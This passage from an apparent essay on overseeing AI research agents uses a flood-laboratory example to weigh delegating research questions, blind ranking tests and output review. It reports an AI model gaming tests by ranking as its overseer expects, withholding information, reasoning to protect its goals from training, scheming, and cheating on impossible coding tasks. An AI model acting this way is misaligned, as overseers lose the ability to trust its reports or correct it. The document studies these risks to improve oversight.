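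*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to train the skill, in which research agents learned only from their decisions about what to investigate. These decisions made up about a quarter of the text the agents produced. After training, the agents were more likely to pursue unresolved questions. But the decisions were about the next step in an investigation, and an agent can make them well while investigating something its overseer doesn't care about.

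Instructions can also widen an agent's search, but the results are uneven. Fujimura's hint coincided with a completely different set of topics. Among the designs that Tang and Yang tested, the one that asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before" moved furthest from its starting papers, with a distance of 0.382 compared with 0.410 for human papers. But its ideas were closer together than those of any other design, so it seems to have moved far in much the same direction each time. Evans found only marginal gains from letting models look up other papers or telling them to answer as a particular kind of scientist.

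The argument is stronger when an agent chooses a research area, where the considerations are broad and examples are few, than when it chooses the twentieth question about one river. An overseer does not have to settle the argument in general. If the agent's choices serve her well on the decisions she might delegate, it matters little whether its skill resembles her own.

### Goals of the agent's own

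An agent might understand exactly what its overseer wants and still prefer something else. Training could leave it with a lasting preference for certain topics or a wish to protect its current aims from change. There is very little evidence that today's research agents choose their questions for these reasons.

The closest recent finding comes from the safety organisation Apollo Research. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in transcripts of ordinary tests, the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future training. For example, when deciding what to do, it considered that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training. The researchers' best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards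 during an earlier stage of training.

The model behaved this way only occasionally, and it seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. The finding does not show that GLM-5.3 has hidden goals, that it would choose research questions to serve them, or that other models do the same. Højmark and Newman are concerned because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals afterwards. An agent that recognises a test of its preferences might therefore give the answers its overseer hopes for. That possibility limits any method of estimating α that relies on asking the agent.

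### Estimating α with a blind ranking

The director can estimate α by having the agent rank a set of questions and working out how much she would lose by following its ranking. The test has four steps:

1. She collects questions from the agent, the laboratory's hydrologists and the regional government. An assistant rewrites them to the same length and style, removes the names, and sorts them into batches of five.
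2. The agent ranks each batch, and the assistant keeps the rankings from her.
3. She gives every question a value. Zero means that the study would be no better than no study at all, and a question worth 80 is one she would accept in exchange for two worth 40.
4. For each batch, the assistant compares the value of the agent's first choice with the value of her own.

The overseer needs to know how much each study is worth to her, not just how the studies rank, because α is a share of her payoff. A ranking doesn't show whether the second-best study is worth almost as much as the best or almost nothing. If the studies don't cost about the same, she should subtract each one's cost before comparing them.

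Suppose the overseer tries four batches of questions. She values the questions in the first batch at 100, 70, 40, 20 and 10, and the agent prefers the one she values at 70.

| Batch | Value of her favourite | Value of the agent's favourite | Average value of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 48 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 42 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 195 | 152 |

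The estimate of α is 195/300, or 0.65, so she would lose about a third of the value by letting the agent choose. Picking at random would be expected to score 152/300, or about 0.51, as the last column shows. Much of the 0.65 therefore comes from having several worthwhile questions on the list rather than from the agent's good judgement.

The rest of the ranking matters if she can afford more than one study from each batch. If the agent's top two in the first batch are the same as hers but in reverse order, and she has the budget for two studies, she loses nothing in that batch by following its ranking.

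Four batches are too few to rely on. The estimate would be 0.80 without the third batch and 0.56 without the second. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 0.15. In the earlier worked example, delegation was worthwhile only if α exceeded 0.5, and wrongly delegating was the worse mistake, so this result would not justify giving up the decision. With forty batches that vary as much as these, the standard error would be about 0.05, but she would have to value 200 questions, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each.

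She can give the same batches to a hydrologist for comparison. If he scores 0.7, the agent's 0.65 looks better than it did. She could also value some of the questions again after a month, without looking at her earlier answers. If her first choices from a month ago now score only 0.85, she can't expect any agent to do much better.

Repeating the test can also help identify the cause of a low score. A fresh copy of the agent has no memory of the first round, so she can reuse the questions and her values. She might add a page about her aims, with examples of past decisions and her reasons for them. If the score rises, the original instructions left out something important. In another round she could tell the agent to assume every question comes with equally good data. If it then ranks small rivers higher, the supply of data was influencing its choices. A gap that remains after both changes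 could come from habits acquired in training, goals of the agent's own, or something the agent knows and she does not.

The test can mislead her if the list leaves out the best question. If a hydrologist had an idea worth 150 that never reached the first batch, the agent's favourite would be worth 47% of the best available study rather than 70%. Such an omission is most likely when the agent writes the whole list, since the studies of narrowing suggest that entire types of question may be missing.

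A test can also easily miss rare but harmful choices. If the agent's favourite in the third batch would have left the laboratory 100 points worse off than doing nothing, the estimate would fall from 0.65 to 0.25. An agent that makes such a choice in one batch out of a hundred will probably pass a test with four batches, and perhaps one with forty.

An agent that recognises a ranking test may rank questions as it expects the director to, then choose differently when it has processor hours to use. The director can check for this by giving the agent a small budget of processor hours for questions of its own choice. She later rates the value of those questions, mixed with others, without knowing which ones the agent chose.

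Hiding the source of the questions does not remove every bias from her own valuations. Evans found that scientists favoured ideas similar to their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. An agent that chose a better but unfamiliar question could therefore get a low score. Polished writing can instead raise a score. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), raters who did not know the source preferred theories by AI to those by human scientists, although the extra complexity of the AI theories did not make their predictions more accurate. The assistant should therefore rewrite every question in the same plain style. Having another AI system value the questions would save time, but Evans found that AI judges agreed only weakly with experts.

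The most serious difficulty is that the director values the questions before anyone has studied them. The α in Aghion and Tirole's model depends on what projects are really worth to her, but the test uses what she thinks they are worth. Suppose the agent ranks soil moisture low because it has found that the satellite readings are useless under dense forest, which covers most of the region. The agent does worse on the test, although its choice was better for her. She could ask for its reasons after the blind round and value the questions again, keeping both sets of valuations. If her valuations change because of a fact she can check, such as a map of the forest, the second estimate is better. If they change only because the agent argued well, she should use the first.

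## Whether the overseer can judge research proposals

The director of the flood laboratory can spend as long as she likes on each question in the blind ranking test, but in an ordinary month her research agent may send proposals much faster than she can study them. She can keep the right to reject any of them and still have almost no influence over what the laboratory studies. If she can't tell a good proposal from a mediocre one, approving is usually her best choice, so she gets the same studies whether she keeps the decision or gives it up.

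### Two minutes per proposal

Suppose the agent splits its work into small studies of about 25 processor hours and sends the director 300 proposals a month. She has ten hours a month to judge them, which allows two minutes for each. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), expert reviewers took an average of 52.5 minutes to assess one short research project. At that pace, she could assess about 11 of the 300.

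If the agent's effort is fixed, keeping the decision is worth eE(1 − α)B to the overseer, by the earlier calculation. The table uses α = 0.65, the estimate from the four batches, and e = 1, which assumes that the agent always knows what the projects are worth. E is the share of proposals she has time to assess.

| Proposals a month | Minutes for each | Share she can assess | Value of keeping the decision, as a share of B |
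|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 100% | 35% |
| 40 | 15 | 29% | 10% |
| 100 | 6 | 11% | 4% |
| 300 | 2 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1% | 0.4% |

These figures are generous, because to overrule the agent she has to know about the alternatives as well as the proposal. Even careful reading may not tell her how well a project will turn out. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea in language technology, which took them 103 hours on average. An AI system had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had produced 19. Experts had already scored the ideas as proposals, and blind reviewers then scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas fell from 5.4 to 3.4 and the human ideas from 4.6 to 4.0. On most measures, a proposal's score was only weakly correlated with the score of the finished work. The AI system used Claude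 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, but experts may still find it hard to foresee results.

Software might help her predict which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system trained to guess which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time and beat 25 human experts by a wide margin, while general-purpose models available then did no better than chance. But the system predicts test scores, and the director also needs to know whether the research would benefit anyone on a small river.

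### How subordinates come to decide

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more subordinates looks less closely at each of them, and each works harder as a result. The best organisation therefore always overloads the superior, giving her more subordinates than she would want if their effort were fixed. Her shortage of time is credible in a way that a promise to leave them alone would not be. If a research agent works equally hard however closely the director looks, overload has no such benefit, and the director should ask for fewer proposals.

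According to *Research with AI Agents* (2026), AI has made proposals so quick to write that research funding programmes can already hardly evaluate them all without AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality when reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle, and suggests limiting how much they receive. Sorting the proposals first is less promising, because an AI that sorts them can make the errors that the review should catch, and having people do it uses up the time that sorting should save.

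Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole consider a project that pays off every day until something better replaces it. While the superior investigates, she loses the α share of the daily payoff that she would have had by approving at once. If she has a chance h of learning the truth on any given day, and interest is negligible, she should approve without looking whenever the project's useful life in days is less than

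α / ((1 − α)·h)

With α at 0.65 and h at 0.1, the threshold is about 19 days. If a forecasting improvement will be useful for 30 days, she should investigate for at most 11 days and then approve it. With α at 0.9, the threshold rises to 90 days. So it can be sensible for her to approve a trusted agent's proposals without judging them.

A superior may also hold back to earn a reputation for overruling only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because the superior who holds back knows of a better project and chooses not to insist on it. The two look the same from the outside, so a director who has stopped reading proposals can easily describe herself as hands-off.

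Adding superiors may not help, because if several people share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate. Suppose the cost of effort is E², as before, B is 1, α is 0.65 and the agent's effort is fixed at 0.6. One overseer then learns what the projects are worth with probability 0.31. If three overseers split the benefit equally, each learns with probability 0.09, and the chance that at least one knows is only 0.23. The result can reverse if the cost of effort rises very steeply, because three small efforts then have a much lower total cost than one large one. Superiors with different aims may investigate more, since they don't trust one another's advice, or they may block more proposals. But Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate can sometimes play them off against each other. An agent that answers to both the director and the regional government might get a study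 approved by stressing accuracy to one and flood warnings to the other.

Keeping authority can make the agent less forthcoming. Suppose the agent knows something that would make the director's own investigation easier, such as which rivers the satellite readings cover. If she has the final say, telling her benefits the agent only when β is greater than its effort, e. Otherwise it does better to leave her uninformed and hope that she approves its favourite. In the earlier worked example, an agent with α and β at 0.8 would tell her, because 0.8 is greater than its effort of 0.588. An agent with both at 0.4 would keep quiet, because its effort was 0.476. The agents that most need checking therefore have the most reason to withhold the information she needs to check them. She can instruct an AI to disclose everything, but that gives her more to read.

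### Who writes the list

A director can choose only among the options she is shown, however much time she has. If the agent had written the first batch of the ranking test and left out her favourite question, she would have compared every option carefully, chosen freely, and still picked the agent's favourite.

Park (*Behavioural feasible set*, 2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Some of that authority belongs to the company that trained the system, because the training limits which recommendations the system will make. Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each offering a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either monitor it or halt production. Park then added pressure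 from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis, and recorded how often models that had favoured the cautious option switched.

| Model | Tests in which the recommendation switched |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% |

A user may want exactly this kind of firmness when the choice concerns food safety. In a second test, which is closer to the choice of research questions, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank five groups with competing requests. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards the figures were 28% and 42%, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A research agent may similarly have a default view of whether accuracy matters more than reaching small communities,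 and the director sees only the resulting list.

Park used small models and simple prompts, and none of the dilemmas involved research. Topics may be easier to shift than moral trade-offs. In Fujimura's development runs, a one-sentence hint coincided with an entirely new set of questions. But a director has to suspect that something is missing before she can ask for it. Adding questions from the hydrologists and the regional government to every list can give her some protection.

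The explanation that comes with a recommendation can also sway the overseer. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 innovations, for a total of 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's written reasons. People with AI help were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. They also made better decisions than people working alone, so following the AI was often right. But adding the written reasons increased agreement without improving decisions further, and there were signs that the reasons led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

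Using a second AI to screen proposals introduces its own bias. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) reports a blind comparison of 32 one-page proposals, one by a person and three by AI systems for each project. Human experts rated the two kinds about equally, but all four AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals roughly a point higher. People came up with all the ideas, so the AI reviewers seem to have favored the way AI systems plan and write.

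### Who knows more about the experiments

The overseer may no longer be the better judge of which methods to use, even when she has time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, but the same AI agent wrote and ran everyone's code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor.

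The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. They measured how much processor time a model needed to reach the same score. A model that took 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 would be twice as efficient as the expert.

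The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of processor time, have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. No model submission in a sample of 540 contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

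On this evidence, the director should assume that a leading agent knows more than she does about which experiment to run next, at least where experiments are quick and easy to score. An agreed score also brings their aims closer. If both want the highest score, α is close to 1 and control over method is worth little to her, whoever knows more.

Choosing experiments within a task is different from choosing the task. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant the problem, and they say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. In their closest test, they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how they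 would be scored.

Other evidence suggests that agents are better at designing experiments than at finding directions. In *rTaste*, most of the small experiments that models proposed were sound, but few opened a new direction. In *IdeaTaste*, experts thought the AI proposals that departed from the field's later work were less feasible than comparable human papers.

The director can therefore save time by leaving the method to the agent and asking only whether she wants each proposal's question answered. She allowed five minutes per question in the ranking test. At that rate, in ten hours she can review 120 of the 300 proposals instead of 11. She can't judge in five minutes whether a study will work, but she may be able to notice that it concerns the wrong rivers.

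### What people stop learning when an AI decides

How much the overseer knows also depends on the arrangement she chooses, since she has less reason to investigate if she delegates. Athey and colleagues show how her advisers can also end up with less reason to investigate.

Suppose the human employee in their model is one of the laboratory's hydrologists. The earlier equations for the agent's effort then apply to him, and E is the chance that the AI knows what the projects are worth.

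When the overseer decides, his knowledge always matters, though less if the AI would have offered him something acceptable anyway. When the AI decides, his knowledge matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens less often as the AI improves. The table keeps B and b at 1 and the cost of effort at 0.625e², with α at 0.8 and β at 0.5. Here, α and β now describe how well the hydrologist's aims match the laboratory's.

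| Chance that the AI knows | Chance that he knows, if he decides | Chance that he knows, if the AI decides | Laboratory's payoff if he decides | Laboratory's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The laboratory should let the hydrologist decide while the AI is mediocre and give the decision to the AI once it is good. Athey and colleagues prove that the AI should always have the final say if E is at least as high as the employee's α. Each choice is sensible when the laboratory makes it, but as the AI improves from 0.5 to 0.8 and takes over the decision, the hydrologist's chance of knowing what the projects are worth falls from 60% to 16%.

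This is harmless in the model under the assumption that the AI recommends what is best for the laboratory. If that assumption is wrong, the hydrologists are the people most likely to notice, but they have stopped looking. In an extension of the model, the AI sometimes recommends the wrong project. When the AI has the final say, the employee works no harder as these mistakes become more common, because he can't overrule it.

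Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* reports research finding that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a reviewer will check a proposal carefully only if he expects to earn at least $10 for it, and he gets a bonus only when he finds a bad one. The bonus has to be at least $100 if one proposal in ten is bad, and at least $1,000 if one in a hundred is.

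Evidence from workplaces is less clear. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters evaluated 44 job applications. According to one summary, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or none. Collins (2024) quotes this summary in *Human-AI collaboration* but questions it.

The laboratory can preserve some knowledge by letting its hydrologists decide a share of the questions, even where the agent would choose slightly better. In the table, when the AI's reliability is 0.8, the laboratory loses about 0.03 per decision this way and triples the hydrologist's chance of knowing what the projects are worth.

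### A named researcher for each question

Heidari and Mohseni want people to keep the choice of research question, but they recognise that nobody can enforce this directly. If an AI ranks a question first and a researcher then pursues it, no observer can tell whether she chose it herself or just accepted the AI's ranking. A rule that researchers must make up their own minds before consulting an AI would require them to give up a useful tool in private, where nobody could check.

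The proposal to make a named researcher answerable for each research question rests on responsibility, which others can test. The people the research affects set priorities, and she chooses questions within them. Humans also set the standards for judging the AI's proposals and make any overrides openly, so that others can contest them. Colleagues test her understanding as they already do, in talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers.

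This mainly affects the researcher's incentives, and doesn't answer the objection that a person can take responsibility for a choice she never made. If she expects hard questions in public, she has a reason to find out what the alternatives were, which raises E in the model. That only works if she has the time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that people need knowledge, visibility and control before they can usefully intervene. Without these, a supervisor may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures she could not have prevented.

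Responsibility should therefore depend on how much a person has to oversee. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar view among legal specialists, who would hold directors and parent companies more liable when they are involved in fewer activities. On that principle, the flood laboratory could limit each person to perhaps ten questions at a time, because if one person's name were on 300, the regional government would know whom to blame but not who had made the decisions.

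Public questioning can also fail to reveal what she knows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether people understand the automated research they oversee, and warns that they might cram beforehand or get their answers from an AI. It recommends a blameless culture without retaliation, so that people can admit to gaps. Such a culture is hard to combine with making one person answerable. A laboratory could keep the audits separate from that accountability by having an outsider run them and report only overall results.

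### Signs that approval is real

The overseer can look for evidence that approvals, including her own, rest on judgement. The simplest evidence is how often reviewers reject proposals. A reviewer who has approved 300 in a row probably isn't reading them, but a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent proposes good studies or has learned what the reviewer turns down. Aghion and Tirole mention measuring real authority by counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates, but warn that the count needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A high rejection rate can also mislead, since a reviewer may reject proposals at random or because she likes being in charge.

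Planted proposals make the rejection rate more informative. An assistant could plant a few deliberately poor proposals in each month's batch, such as a study that repeats last year's work. Suppose one reviewer rejects 20% of the ordinary proposals and 20% of the planted ones, while another rejects 5% of the ordinary ones and 80% of the planted ones. Only the second is telling good proposals from bad, even though the first looks stricter on ordinary proposals. The planted proposals have to be about as hard to spot as real mistakes, or the test will overstate how well reviewers catch those mistakes.

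A reviewer can also give her reasons before she reads the agent's case, since reasons written afterwards prove little, as the study by Herdağdelen and colleagues showed. The laboratory's software could show her the bare question, record her verdict and reasons, and only then reveal the agent's ranking. This partly meets the objection that nobody can observe a choice, because the record would show what she first thought and how often she changed her mind. She could still consult another AI on her phone. The test may also be unfair to an experienced scientist who recognises a good question but can't easily explain why it is good.

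Agreement between two independent reviewers may be weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it can be chance. If each approves 95% of proposals at random, they will agree on about 90% of them. Two people may also agree because each asked an AI for help and the AI systems raised the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

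Careful reviewers often disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier judgments, so disagreement doesn't show that they are careless. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The consistency of their overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. One person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points out of ten to clearly show a change of mind.

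If two reviewers both reject most of the planted proposals but differ on the rest, they are probably reading carefully and weighing things differently. If they agree on nearly everything and approve the planted ones, the agent is probably making the decisions.

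## When checking final results is enough

A director who can't judge 300 proposals a month could instead spend her ten hours reviewing finished studies and let her research agent choose its own questions. With this kind of output review, the agent never waits for approval, and she can judge what a study found rather than guess how it will turn out.

Output review is enough when four conditions hold together:

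1. Correctness is cheap to check. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds. But a method for predicting once-in-a-century floods fails this condition, because the director might wait decades for a flood to test it on.
2. The value of the question shows in the result, or wasted effort is cheap. A program that halves the cost of running forecasts proves its worth on the next electricity bill. An accurate study of a big, well-measured river gives no sign that the hours should have gone to small ones.
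3. The investigation itself does no harm. Suppose the agent wants to know how quickly people react to warnings, and sends a false one to a real town. Residents may ignore the next warning, whatever the director thinks of the paper.
4. The result does not change who decides next. This fails if the agent compares its own choice of questions with the hydrologists' choices, and the director relies on that study to decide whether the hydrologists keep their jobs.

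### Correct answers to less valuable questions

Suppose the laboratory can run 100 projects a year. The director's questions are hard, so only half of the projects on them succeed, but each success is worth 10. The agent prefers easier questions, on which 80% of projects succeed and each success is worth 4. The top row of the table shows the outcome, and each of the other rows changes one number.

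| Change to the example | Correct results, director chooses | Correct results, agent chooses | Value, director chooses | Value, agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 500 | 320 |
| The agent's questions are worth 7 each | 50 | 80 | 500 | 560 |
| The agent needn't wait for approval and completes 200 projects | 50 | 160 | 500 | 640 |
| Only a quarter of the director's questions succeed | 25 | 80 | 250 | 320 |
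| Choosing each question costs the director 2 | 50 | 80 | 300 | 320 |

With no changes, a reviewer who counts correct results sees 60% more of them after the agent takes over, while their total value falls by 36%. Checking the 80 results more carefully would not help, because they are already correct. The agent does not have to be unusually bad to cause such a loss. If the director's questions are the best available, the agent delivers 0.64 of the value she could have had, close to the α of 0.65 she estimated from her four batches.

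The director does better by delegating in all the other rows. But the agent produces more correct results in every row, so counting them doesn't show whether she is gaining or losing. She could find out by valuing a random sample of the finished studies. With 100 projects and an 80% success rate, the agent's correct results have to be worth 6.25 each on average to match her 500. Valuing them takes the same judgement about rivers and residents as choosing questions does, so she still has to decide what matters, but for a dozen studies instead of hundreds, and with the findings in front of her.

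Her loss also depends on whether the projects compete for the same processor hours. If computing were nearly free, she could run her own 100 projects as well as the agent's and get 820. She would then lose almost nothing from the agent's preference for easy questions, as long as somebody had time to check all the results.

### What it costs to check

That time may be the scarcest resource of all. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, growth will depend on how much of it people can verify. In their model, it is safe to hand a task to AI only if the AI does it for less than a person's wage and a person can check the outcome within the budget for checking. The cost of checking is

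w × t / S

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, and S is the checker's stock of experience, which lets her foresee some outcomes without waiting.

Suppose the flood laboratory pays a checker $500 a day, her experience counts as 5, and the director will spend up to $10,000 on checking a study. Dividing her pay by her experience gives a cost of $100 for each day of waiting. If a score on past floods arrives in a day, the check costs $100. Watching a new method through a 90-day flood season costs $9,000, which is still within the director's limit, but waiting ten years for a rare flood costs $365,000. The checker might read for only an hour in each case, but Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost because whoever approves a result remains responsible for it until an error can no longer surface.

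Experience is harder to increase than computing power, because people gain it by doing routine work, which AI is taking over. If S falls from 5 to 4, the season-long check costs $11,250, which exceeds the budget. Hiring more experienced people may not help if their pay rises faster than their experience. For example, if pay is proportional to experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with four times the experience earns eight times as much but takes a quarter of the time, so each check costs twice as much.

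The two costs divide tasks into four zones. The zones in the table come from the model, and the examples from the flood laboratory.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone: scoring a forecasting method on past floods | Runaway risk zone: predicting how a river will behave in fifty years |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone: repairing a river gauge | Pure tacit zone: earning a town's trust in flood warnings |

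Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from the right column to the left. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI in the runaway risk zone anyway, because a firm gets the savings while others bear part of the damage.

An answer can be easy to check even when nobody understands how the AI reached it. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and the folded shapes of proteins. They contrast these with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. A quick check can also be misleading. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

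When people can't check everything, they check a sample. If four of the agent's 80 finished studies are wrong and the director examines ten at random, she will miss all four 58% of the time. She could have a second AI check every study, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. If the agent makes an error in 10% of its studies and the checker misses one error in ten, 1% of all the studies will have undetected errors. If the checker misses six in ten because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, 6% will. In both cases, the laboratory would report that it had checked every study.

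Catalini and colleagues also estimate how much AI work goes to waste:

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

Here L is the amount of AI work, s is the share that people can verify, and τ measures how well the AI's aims match theirs, from 0 to 1. With 100 units of work, τ at 0.6 and s at 0.5, 20 units are wasted. If people verify everything, the waste is zero even when the AI's aims match theirs poorly. This holds only if verifying a result includes judging whether it was worth having. In the example of the 100 projects, the laboratory loses 180 even if the reviewer confirms that every result is correct.

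The paper derives these results from assumptions, not measurements. Its formulas are most useful for showing an overseer where to spend money. Halving the wait for an answer saves as much as doubling a checker's experience, and is often quicker to arrange. In the flood laboratory, the director could withhold some records of past floods from the agent and use them to test its methods.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

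Open-ended research takes a lot of work to check, and agents are also worse at it than at tasks where success is easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call this gap a "growing chasm". They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

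The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But they dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests, and never fundamentally changed direction after that. The researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Repeating one experiment with a different model led to a similar outcome.

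Output review worked here in that nobody mistook the papers for good ones. But it needed reviewers who had spent months on the same question, and few overseers will have such reviewers. Ordinary expert review is much less reliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

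Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own approach to the question and knew that an AI had written the work. Du and Chung's agents did better, recovering most of the findings of three conference papers. A single experiment also can't show that the gap is growing, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs with newer models. There is some sign that a gap remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

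### When human judgement is the only check

A convincing paper with a hidden mistake can do far more harm than an obviously bad one, which wastes some money and a few days of the overseer's reading time. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research is especially likely to produce such mistakes when human judgement is the only check. They focus on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Their argument doesn't depend on the research agents having bad intentions.

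Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a proof, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, but people reliably recognise one in a photograph. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about an AI's behaviour in the world. They say that steering a body of research is another, because it requires judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. If so, the overseer can't expect to notice a bad choice of direction just by reading the results.

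Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. An AI may also make errors that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being evaluated. Agents can produce more work than people have time to read, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

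Bowkis and colleagues offer these as reasons for concern but don't measure how often such errors escape review. Many current errors are easy to catch. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and a reviewer who knows that a task is impossible will be suspicious of any success.

Studies that are each sound can also lead to a false conclusion when combined. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. The company runs studies that a safe system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. After ten independent passes, the chance that the system is scheming is about 0.1%. But if all ten studies rest on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, ten passes provide no more evidence than one,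 and the chance is still about 33%. Research agents that share the same training are likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer who reads the studies one at a time may never notice the shared assumption.

Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment work doesn't rely on fallible human judgement. They chose faults that public tests can measure, and the agents never saw the test questions. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, so it couldn't change its explanation to fit them. For each of the ten faults, the highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model in a further test that the agents didn't know about.

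This is a good defence of automating work that people can measure, but it doesn't refute the rest of the argument. People still had to decide whether the tests measured the right thing, and the method that did well on one test of prompt injection failed on two others. Some of the tests also use an AI model to grade answers, which raises the problem of shared blind spots again.

A more ambitious reply is that AI systems trained on checkable tasks will also become good at other tasks. They already write well, for example, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people can judge writing, so developers can train for it directly. On a task that people judge badly, nobody could tell whether the skill had carried over. Another option is to break a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but some of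 the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and existing methods for recombining them don't handle shared assumptions well.

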